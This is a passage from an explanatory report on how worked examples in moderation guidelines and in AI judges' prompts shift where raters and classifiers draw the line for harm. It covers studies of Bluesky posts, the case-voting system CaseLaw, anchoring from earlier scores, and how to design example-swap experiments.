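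Datasets can also mix labels from different versions of a guideline. If half the labels come from raters with a threshold of 5 and half from raters with a threshold of 6, the classifier's threshold is 5.5, and its probabilities rise more gradually, as if the raters had been less consistent. The result is worse if the topics changed along with the guideline. A classifier trained on old labels for posts about elections and new labels for posts about vaccines could learn a different threshold for each topic. *ALTO* avoided this by relabelling earlier posts and keeping only the latest label.

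Modern models also learn a great deal about harm before they are trained on any rater's labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on identical preferences. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions favoured words about achievement and freedom more, and the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships more. Largely removing this difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a third base model still differed after that many. The study did not examine harm thresholds, but a model trained on only a few thousand safety labels might similarly end up between the line it learned in pretraining and the raters' line.

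How far shifted labels move a model's line can also depend on the training method. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, the most permissive of which allowed everything. When they fine-tuned a model directly on the labels from that policy, it called every image safe, even under the other four policies. When they used reinforcement learning on the same labels, the model's accuracy under that policy rose only from 47% to 50%, and its scores under the others changed little.

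## Examples placed in the prompts of AI judges

Labelled examples in an AI judge's prompt affect its verdicts directly, with no raters or training in between.

### From example to verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given all the text so far. An example added to the prompt becomes part of that text, so it changes the probabilities without changing the model's parameters, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Suppose the forum's prompt shows the post about voting, the label "harmful" and then the email joke. The model becomes more likely to label the joke "harmful", partly because the joke resembles the post and partly because language models tend to continue patterns.

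*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small safety classifier in which the last step is easy to see. An operator supplies an instruction, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The model computes one number for "yes", z₁, and another for "no", z₀. Its score is

s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

and the cut-off is 0.5, the score at which the two numbers are equal.

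Suppose that z₁ − z₀ = a(x − t) for a post of severity x, where t is the threshold. If a set of examples adds the same amount b to this difference for every post, the threshold moves to t − b/a. With t = 5, a = 2 and b = 1, it falls to 4.5. Sensitivity depends on a, which does not change, so the operator could restore the old threshold by raising the probability cut-off from 0.5 to 0.73. This does not work if the examples add more for some posts, such as those that resemble a harmful example, than for others.

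In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that the examples in a prompt shifted GPT-3's answers by a roughly constant amount. The model favoured the most common label among the examples and the label of the last one. They estimated the shift by having the model classify a meaningless input such as "N/A", and then corrected for it. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas current judges can apply a written policy as well as continue a pattern.

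Developers still have to decide which examples to show and in what order. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a new set for each YouTube video, looking for examples that together covered its main features, and put the most relevant one last, next to the video. With as few as eight examples, language models detected harm better than two widely used moderation services. The models are now old (Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini), and half of the videos were harmful. A judge that tends to answer "harmful" loses little on such a test, but it would wrongly flag many posts on a real platform, where nearly every post is harmless.

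### A written policy against past decisions

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared written rules with examples on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and disagreements that they could not resolve went to a third. The posts came in four groups of 1,000:

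- random posts, of which only about 24 were harmful
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- posts that closely resembled those but had no label
- posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, all of them harmless

In the first condition, the judges' prompt contained Bluesky's full policy of about 3,000 words, with definitions, principles and detailed rules. In the second, it contained only the short definitions and a set of past decisions: ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose either random posts, the most typical posts for each label, or the posts most similar to the one under review.

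Typical examples worked best. Across ten models, judges given typical examples wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless random posts, compared with 17.2% for judges given random examples and 28.7% for those given the most similar ones. The table compares typical examples with the full policy on the random posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

| Judge and guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
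|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Typical examples greatly changed the judgments of Gemma 4, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), even though F1 scores were similar whichever kind of guidance a judge got. With typical examples, it caught 22 of the 24 harmful posts instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to 49. Catching six more harmful posts is worth about 27 more false alarms only if missing a harmful post is at least 4.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

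Twenty-four posts are too few to show whether the examples changed the threshold, sensitivity or both. The posts that resembled moderated ones are more informative, because about 346 of them were harmful. We can estimate how often each judge flagged harmless posts from the published precision and recall, and use that rate to estimate its sensitivity. Each cell gives the figure with the full policy, then with typical examples.

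| Judge | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 88%, 98% | 16%, 22% | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87%, 88% | 12%, 11% | 2.3, 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86%, 95% | 18%, 29% | 2.0, 2.2 |

The three judges responded differently to the same kind of change. Gemini's judgments barely changed. GPT-5.6 lowered its threshold and became only slightly better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Gemma 4 also lowered its threshold, but it improved more at telling them apart.

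Gemma's improvement may not be due to the examples. Many of them contained images, which made the prompt too long for open-weight models, so Majumdar and colleagues had these models judge each post in three separate calls, about sexual, graphic and hostile content, and counted a flag in any call. Splitting the task this way might make a judge more accurate, and it also gives the judge three chances to flag each post, which makes a flag more likely. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, and it flagged 34% of the random posts, while a general-purpose model from the same developer flagged 10%. Isolating the effect of the examples would require splitting the written policy into three calls too.

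The written policy mostly made judges more lenient. With only the short definitions, they flagged far more random posts than the researchers had, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved their flag rates. Some of these rules are exceptions, such as one that permits crude language about a situation rather than a person. Past removals can't easily convey an exception, because they show only what moderators took down. Bluesky had moderated 27 posts that Gemma 4 passed under the full policy but flagged when given typical examples. The researchers had judged 22 of these harmless, including mild insults and comments on political debates.

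Examples also cost more. Running GPT-5.6 on all 4,000 posts cost $63 with the full policy and about $2,000 with typical examples.

### Why the most similar examples caused over-flagging

For many AI judges, the examples most similar to the post being rated were the worst choice. Llama 4 flagged 49% of random posts when given the most similar examples and 23% when given typical ones. For Gemma 3, the figures were 55% and 28%. A lawyer would expect the opposite, since the closest precedent is usually thought the most useful, and so would anyone who accepts the exemplar account of how people learn categories.

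Most of the examples were violations. A prompt with all the examples had 90 violations and ten safe posts, and the separate calls for open-weight models had two to four violations for every safe post. If a judge worked like the generalized context model, a post equally similar to every example would have a 90% chance of being labeled harmful with the full prompt, and a 67% to 80% chance in the separate calls. About 2% of the random posts were harmful.

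But the imbalance was the same for typical and random examples, so it can't explain the difference on its own. It probably matters more when the examples are similar to the post. A football fan's complaint about a referee is easy to distinguish from typical pornography, however many pornographic examples the prompt contains. If the prompt instead contains the ten moderated posts for each label that are closest to the complaint, many of them will be angry, sweary or about football. The safe examples all came from verified organisations, so even the closest of those may read like a press release, and the complaint then looks much more like the violations.

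The errors fit this explanation. Judges wrongly called harmless random posts "rude" 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with the most similar ones.

Some of the examples, which were decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, may also have been wrong. The researchers judged 16% of the moderated posts in their own test set to be harmless. If the examples contained a similar share of mistakes, they reflected a stricter standard than the one the researchers used to score the judges. Searching for moderated posts that resemble a harmless post may be especially likely to find those mistakes.

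The experiment therefore shows only that similar examples can be harmful when violations far outnumber safe posts and the safe posts come from a different kind of author, not that similar examples are harmful in themselves. Repeating it with equal numbers of allowed and removed posts from ordinary users would show how much of the over-flagging remains. Not every model had the problem, as Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged less than 6% of random posts with every kind of example.

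The comparison of random with typical examples is probably the closest here to an experiment that swaps examples for judging harmful content. In both cases, the judges had the same definitions and the same number of past decisions from the same source, and nobody chose either set of decisions to make the judges stricter. The false-alarm rate still differed by 3.6 percentage points on average.

### Moving the line by relabelling cases

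Some developers want the examples to set the line. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns the post into a structured summary that keeps its riskiest phrases word for word.
2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure its similarity to the summaries of past cases.
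3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
4. Those cases vote on the label.

A case i can vote only if its similarity to the post, sᵢ, is at least as high as the case's own minimum, τᵢ. The number of votes for label ℓ is

n(ℓ) = number of retrieved cases with label ℓ and sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the system picks the one whose voters are more similar to the post on average. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. Cases in which the harm is only implied have a higher minimum, so they can vote only on very similar posts.

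The last step counts the cases' labels without using a language model, so the effect of changing a label is easy to calculate. Suppose seven cases count toward the verdict on the forum's email joke, with four labeled allowed and three labeled harmful. The joke stays up. If the policy's author then decides that jokes about older people's incompetence are demeaning and relabels one of the four as harmful, the joke comes down by four votes to three. This isn't bias, because the author chose the change and can trace the new verdict to a particular case.

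Lu and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women and set aside 5,000 for testing. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The researchers then revised the policy to exempt, for example, constructive advice and factual accounts of one individual's behaviour. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives recall averaged over the four levels.

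| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled cases | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (a trained classifier that also sees retrieved examples) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Prompted model with unchanged examples | 64.9% | 53.8% |

The prompted model and the fine-tuned model were both versions of Qwen3.5. A system that did not adapt to the revision would usually get the relabelled fifth of the posts wrong, so we would expect a score of 78.6% to fall to about 63%. Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model scored only slightly higher, so they had apparently learned little of the new policy. The prompted model still had its old examples, by design. The test is good evidence that new labels change CaseLaw's judgments in the way its operators want, but it is a less fair comparison of the methods.

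Relabelling is also a lot of work. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases would have needed new labels. Lu and colleagues suggest finding the affected cases with keyword and similarity searches, then having moderators check them.

The same researchers also varied the mix of labels in the library while keeping its size at 40,000 cases. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 77% to 51%. Near-duplicates had a similar effect, presumably because they give one decision several votes. These results make it more plausible that the 90 violations in the Bluesky prompts contributed to over-flagging, although a language model doesn't necessarily treat examples as votes.

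### Earlier scores in the prompt

An AI judge may also see an earlier verdict on the item it is judging, for example when a chatbot revises a rejected answer and resubmits it. That verdict is about the item itself and doesn't illustrate the rule, so it isn't a worked example. It is closer to the anchor values in experiments on people's estimates (see "Anchoring and comparison effects in judgments of severity").

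In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, not harmful content. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark. The table shows how the average score and pass rate differed from those in a condition without this information.

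| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though the drop in Llama 3.3 70B was trivial. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these effect sizes may not apply to newer judges.

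The effect of the earlier score may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where a judge starts from that score and adjusts too little. If it were, a 1.0 should lower the rating more than a 3.9 does. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the first digit of its rating was almost always a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, however, its ratings rose by 0.27 for each point of the earlier score. Perhaps the judge treats any failing score as evidence that the text has problems, which would be sensible if the score were real. The experiment can't test this explanation because every earlier score was a fail and came with the wording about a revision. Earlier scores of 4.5 or 5 would help, since an anchor should then raise the ratings of weaker texts.

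Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score did not help on the summarisation task. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.43 without the warning and 0.46 with it. Telling it to analyse the text step by step increased the fall to 0.63. The warning did stop ratings from rising with the earlier score, so someone checking only for that effect would have thought the warning worked.

The warning did help when the model assigned categories instead of scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check 219 marketing messages against compliance rules, a task closer to moderation. An older classifier had labelled all of these messages correctly. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. Each result comes from one model and one task, so it is unclear whether warnings generally work better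 for categories than for scores.

The older classifier mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it judged the messages without the old label, but only 11% when it had the old label. An AI judge that reviews appeals against moderation decisions should therefore probably not be given the first decision before it makes its own.

### Reference answers with a score

A scored reference answer is more like a worked example, because it is a different text from the one the judge has to score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Qwen3 and Mistral Small as judges. The models scored answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and some prompts included a reference answer to the same question with its score.

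When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give the answers they were judging scores similar to the reference's, an effect called assimilation. A reference with a score of 5 did not pull scores towards 5 in the same way, and it brought the judges' scores closest to those of human raters. It still changed between 35% and 49% of individual scores compared with a prompt that had no reference.

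Li and colleagues generated a separate reference for each score from 1 to 4, so a reference with a score of 2 was also a worse answer than one with a score of 4. The scores may have shifted because the judge copied the number beside the reference, or because it compared the reference with the answer it was rating. A researcher would have to show the same reference with different scores to separate these explanations. The advantage of a top-scoring reference may also not apply to harmful content. For a factual question, such a reference works partly as an answer key, but an example of an extremely harmful post doesn't show whether a mild joke is allowed.

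The researchers began this work after a practical problem with a judge that scored a financial advice assistant. When they added a single example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. Guideline writers would worry most about this effect, but the researchers give no figures for it.

### Other choices in the prompt

Examples are only one of the things a developer has to choose. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* describes a test of seven models on the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had given to human annotators under five screen layouts. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers varied three features of the prompt:

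- whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, and in which order
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

This gave 12 designs, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each one. Repeated runs of the same design gave very consistent labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs, the median kappa for the same model fell to 0.76. A developer who ran one prompt several times would conclude that the judge was reliable, and would not notice that it labelled tweets differently under another reasonable prompt. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

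Design affected the models more than it affected people. The human annotators had not stated their confidence, so the fairest comparison uses the six designs that did not ask for it. For hate speech, the models' flag rates had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across these designs, compared with 2.7 across the human layouts. For offensive language, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. The comparison is approximate because the human and model designs were not identical.

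The effects also differed in direction. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by about six points for people but raised it by nearly three points for the models. Showing six tweets at once raised the hate-speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. A team that tests a guideline on people or an earlier model therefore can't assume that its current judge will respond the same way.

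The researchers list the choice of examples among the things they did not test, but the examples may have varied unintentionally. In their sample prompts, the single-tweet version ends with one model answer, for a tweet that is offensive but not hate speech. The six-tweet version adds a second, for a tweet with a racist slur that counts as both offensive and hate speech. If the full experiment used these prompts, part of the apparent effect of showing six tweets could come from the extra example.

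## Choosing examples and measuring their effect

Most of the evidence on how to choose worked examples comes from other tasks, so the writer of the forum's rule on age should treat any set of examples as a guess and test it on her own raters.

### What each choice costs

A close pair consists of an allowed post and a harmful one that differ as little as possible. The policy's author might mark "Nobody over 70 is fit to vote" as harmful and "Nobody over 70 in my family bothers to vote" as allowed. Matched pairs worked well in teaching research, but they force her to decide cases she might prefer to leave open. A wrong label on a borderline post also misleads raters about many similar posts. And pairs go out of date quickly, because a small policy change can reverse the label on one post in a pair while leaving the clear examples intact.

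Each pair shows only one distinction, so the writer also has to decide which groups and harms the pairs will cover. A policy that protects eight groups from five kinds of harm has 40 combinations, and a pair for each would take 80 examples, which few raters would read. Eight pairs could cover every group and every kind of harm at least once. But if the only example about migrants is a threat and the only one about older people is a joke, raters may conclude that jokes about migrants are fine.

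Training can allow raters to be given more examples. The ten students who labelled videos for *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of harmful YouTube content, had examples for each subcategory and sample videos for each category of harm. Raters also recognize some harms without detailed instructions. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, they often reported bias and sexual content although the instructions barely mentioned either. Without examples, however, each rater decides alone how much bias is acceptable.

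Named concepts did better than bare images in the "toy dog" experiment, and giving a reason with each example may help in a similar way. But the policy's author has to check what else each reason covers. For example, "Harmful because it treats older people as incompetent" would also cover a doctor's post about dementia and driving.

The guideline should also state whether the rule or the example prevails when they conflict. If the example prevails, a single labelling error becomes policy. If the rule prevails, raters have to notice the conflict, which is difficult when the rule is vague. Most people in LeFevre and Dixon's experiments followed the example anyway. The safest instruction is probably to follow the rule and report the example, which requires someone to read the reports.

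A rule and its examples can easily conflict when different people edit each. In the interview study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one expert reported frequently revising clients' guidelines, and others described requirements getting lost between teams.

### Different examples for different raters

Instead of choosing one set, the writer could give each rater six random examples from a larger approved pool. Suppose each set shifts a rater's threshold by an accidental amount, and these shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 severity points. If everyone gets the same set, all the labels carry its shift. If the forum spreads its raters evenly over 25 sets, the average shift has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√25, or 0.1. A classifier trained on the pooled labels would then put its line close to where the author wants it.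 (Randomising doesn't remove a pull that the whole pool shares. If every approved example is extreme, so is every set.)

Giving raters different examples works poorly when a policy is meant to set one fixed line. Suppose the line for removal is at a severity of 5, a post has a severity of 5.5, and raters' impressions of it vary with a standard deviation of 1. A rater whose examples lowered her threshold to 4.5 has an 84% chance of removing the post, compared with 50% for a rater whose examples raised hers to 5.5. If only one rater judges the post, these differences don't average out for the user who wrote it. An appeal may go to a rater with different examples, who could reverse the decision even though both raters followed their guidelines.

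The forum could combine the two approaches. Every rater should see the examples that settle cases the rule left open, because those cases must be decided the same way every time, but the examples that only illustrate the rule can vary between raters. If the forum records who saw which set, it can also use its everyday labelling to test the examples continuously.

### An example-swap experiment, step by step

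A team that wants to know whether its choice of examples matters can test it directly:

1. Before anyone chooses examples, the policy's author labels several hundred posts as allowed, harmful or undecided. A second person who knows the policy does the same independently, and they discuss their disagreements.
2. A researcher sets most of these posts aside for testing and builds two example sets from the rest. The sets have the same number of allowed and harmful posts, similar lengths, and either no reasons or the same ones. The author approves both as illustrations of the same rule.
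3. People who have seen neither set rank the test posts by severity.
4. The researcher randomly assigns raters to the two sets and keeps the rule, screen layout, pay and practice questions the same.
5. All raters label posts from the same test pool, each in a different random order.
6. The researcher estimates each group's threshold and sensitivity, following a plan written before the ratings began.
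7. The researcher trains or prompts an AI judge on each version and compares the judges on the answers from step 1.

The author labels the test posts first so that the example sets can't influence her answers. Posts she marks "undecided" are useful only for showing that the sets differ.

The test pool should contain many posts near the line between harmful and acceptable, where a small shift in judgment changes the most labels. Kern and colleagues sampled tweets by how three earlier annotators had voted on each, to get varying amounts of disagreement. A researcher could do the same and take extra posts from those on which the annotators disagreed.

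Ranking posts by severity should not involve a threshold, and ordinary rating scales are unreliable for this. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated how positive or negative 180 terms were on a nine-point scale, then rated them again a few minutes to a few days later. When a rating changed, it moved by 1.27 points on average. Best-worst scaling instead shows people a few items at a time and has them pick the two extremes, which here would be the most and least severe posts.

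The effect of the examples may fade as raters work. Researchers can check for this by showing raters some early posts again later. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an annoying turn of phrase, measured drift by repeating 40 early items from each batch under new identifiers.

Comparing one set of extreme examples with one set of boundary examples can show only that those two sets affect ratings differently. To find out whether boundary examples work better in general, the researcher needs several sets of each kind, with a few raters for each set.

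### Separating the threshold from sensitivity

The researcher fits the formula for the chance of a flag, Φ((s − t)/σ), separately for each group of raters, where s is the post's severity, t the threshold and σ the spread of raters' impressions. A smaller σ means greater sensitivity. The formula should also include a term for each rater's own strictness, so that a few unusually strict raters in one group don't look like an effect of the examples. The table shows three invented results for a test pool with equal numbers of posts at severities 4, 5 and 6.

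| Example set | Flagged at 4 | Flagged at 5 | Flagged at 6 | Overall flag rate | t | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 50% | 84% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| B | 7% | 31% | 69% | 36% | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |

Compared with set A, set B raises the threshold by half a point. Set C doubles sensitivity but leaves the overall flag rate unchanged.

### How many raters?

Suppose the researcher expects flag rates of 20% with one set and 25% with the other. She wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the sets don't differ. The number of independent ratings each group needs is

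n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates. This gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

Ratings by the same person are not independent, because some raters are stricter than others. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found a noticeable number of raters whose average scores were far from everyone else's. Some may have had unusual items, which is another reason to use one test pool. If each rater labels m posts and ratings by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the researcher multiplies n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs about 3,760 ratings, or 76 raters.

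Giving each rater more posts is a poor substitute for hiring more raters. With 200 ratings each, a group still needs 60 raters, and the number never falls below about 55, however many posts they label. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption to check in a pilot, because at 0.10 each group would need 129 raters with 50 ratings each.

The choice of test posts also affects how many ratings are needed to detect a shift. If all the posts have the same severity, the difference between flag rates of 20% and 25% corresponds to a threshold shift of 0.17σ. For posts exactly on the line, the same shift raises the flag rate from 50% to 57%, which takes about 880 independent ratings per group to detect. Detecting the shift with posts that only 2% of raters flag takes about 4,100 per group.

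When half the test posts are harmful, detecting a change in sensitivity (d′) takes about four times as many independent ratings as detecting an equally large change in the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. d′ is the difference between two z-values, while the threshold is half their sum with the sign reversed, so its standard error is half as large. However, a strict rater flags more harmful posts and more benign ones, so her strictness largely cancels out of d′. Repeated ratings from the same person therefore add less uncertainty to d′ than to the threshold.

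The experiment is inexpensive. Paying 152 raters for half an hour each would cost $1,140 at $15 an hour, the rate in *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study that labelled online media.

A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't prove that the two sets are interchangeable. With 76 raters per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the measured gap. A team that wants to show its examples make no difference should decide beforehand how large a gap it can tolerate and recruit enough raters to rule out anything larger.

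### Comparing the AI judges

The researcher repeats each training run several times when testing a trained judge. A prompted judge can label every test post with each example set in turn, so random assignment is unnecessary. In either case, she should report missed harm and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same even when the judge's threshold for harm shifts.

Prompt design can add far more uncertainty than sampling does. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the estimated share of offensive tweets had a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone. The margin grew to 11.1 points after accounting for other reasonable prompt designs, and to 12.8 after also accounting for the choice of model. For hate speech, the margin from all three sources was 17.7 points.

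A five-point gap between two example sets might therefore disappear or reverse under a slightly different prompt. The researcher should test both sets under several prompt designs and report the average gap and how much it varies. She can't rely on the model's stated confidence to find the unstable labels, because that confidence was better at predicting whether the model would repeat its answer than whether people would agree with it.

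### Anchoring vignettes

Raters differ in strictness before they see any examples. One way to measure this is with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of common cases that everyone judges. (The name has nothing to do with the anchoring bias that Tversky and Kahneman studied.)

King, Murray and colleagues developed the method for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

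Respondents also answered the same question about five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Moses, couldn't vote, felt that nobody in government cared and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues recoded each respondent's answer relative to their ratings of the five people, the order of the two countries reversed.

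The recoding also works for severity scores. Suppose two raters on the forum score the same three vignette posts, then the joke about the grandson and the email. Anna gives the vignettes 3, 5 and 8, and the joke 5. Ben gives the vignettes 2, 3 and 5, and the joke 4. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from 1 (below all of them) to 7 (above all of them), with even numbers marking ties. Anna's joke ties with her middle vignette, so its position is 4. Ben's falls between his middle and top vignettes, so its position is 5. Ben therefore judged the joke more severely than Anna did, although he gave it a lower number.

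The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they are judging. Vignette equivalence means everyone perceives a given vignette as having the same level of the quality being rated, apart from random error.

Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015), using health surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and 4,528 people in a separate study. Response consistency held fairly well, but vignette equivalence often failed between countries and between social classes. They give the example of a character who sees a doctor every year, which may suggest a routine check-up to readers in a rich country and poor health to readers in a poor one.

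Posts in African American English could cause the same problem, because raters may read them differently depending on whether they know the dialect. Vignettes should therefore use posts that all raters understand the same way, but a rater's threshold on such posts may not reliably predict how she judges posts that use dialect, irony or slang.

Vignettes can also act as examples. King and colleagues recommended asking people about themselves first. But in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, Hopkins and King (2010) found in randomised experiments that putting the vignettes first led people to define the scale more similarly. They saw this as communicating the question better, not as a bias.

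If raters in an example-swap experiment judge the vignettes before reading the guideline, the researcher learns how strict they were at the start, but the vignettes may weaken the effect of the examples. If they judge the vignettes afterwards, the examples' effect is already in their answers. With enough raters, random assignment makes the groups similar without vignettes. Vignettes are more useful when a company has to compare existing teams that it can't randomise.

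*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes an alternative that doesn't need common cases. It uses raters' written explanations to convert four-category judgments into scores from 0 to 100, and the conversion did not reduce agreement in the researchers' test. But moderators who judge hundreds of posts a day are unlikely to have time to explain each decision.

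### How often guidelines are published

Other researchers need to see the guideline to repeat an example-swap experiment or to check an existing dataset for the effects of the guideline's examples. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers in language technology. Researchers had released usable guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks. The share rose from 20.1% for 2018–2021 to 39.8% for 2022–2025.

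These figures are approximate. "Released" meant that someone could realistically repeat the task from the materials. That is hard to judge, and two people checking the same tasks by hand agreed only 66% of the time. The researchers found the papers by searching for terms such as "human annotation", which may favour papers that document their annotation well. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech were not consistently better documented than the rest.

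The audit did not count worked examples separately, so a guideline could qualify as released even if some of the examples raters saw were missing. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording instructions, scoring criteria and examples as separate items. Of the four earlier documentation schemes it reviewed, only one covered guidelines for annotators. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, includes whether the documentation mentions guidelines, but a dataset's creators could mention them without publishing them.

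*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) recommends releasing the guideline or a detailed summary, and reporting how annotators were trained and how disagreements were settled. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) gives an example of a guideline deposited as a separate file with its own permanent identifier, so other researchers can cite it. For AI judges, Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers to report the exact model version, prompts, decision rules and sampling settings. The full prompt would include the examples and their order.

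Some examples are discussed but never added to the written guideline. In *Directed Social Regard*, annotators and researchers refined the definitions and worked through edge cases in group discussions. A case that raters have debated may influence them more than one they have only read, so a team should also record the cases it discusses, the answers it reaches and who was present. Draws and colleagues suggest using their checklist of cognitive biases before collecting data and again when documenting it, because crowdsourcing researchers rarely report such biases.

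Boundary examples show people how to write abuse that just stays within the rules, so platforms have a reason to keep them private. A platform worried about this could share its current examples with outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them once it has replaced them.
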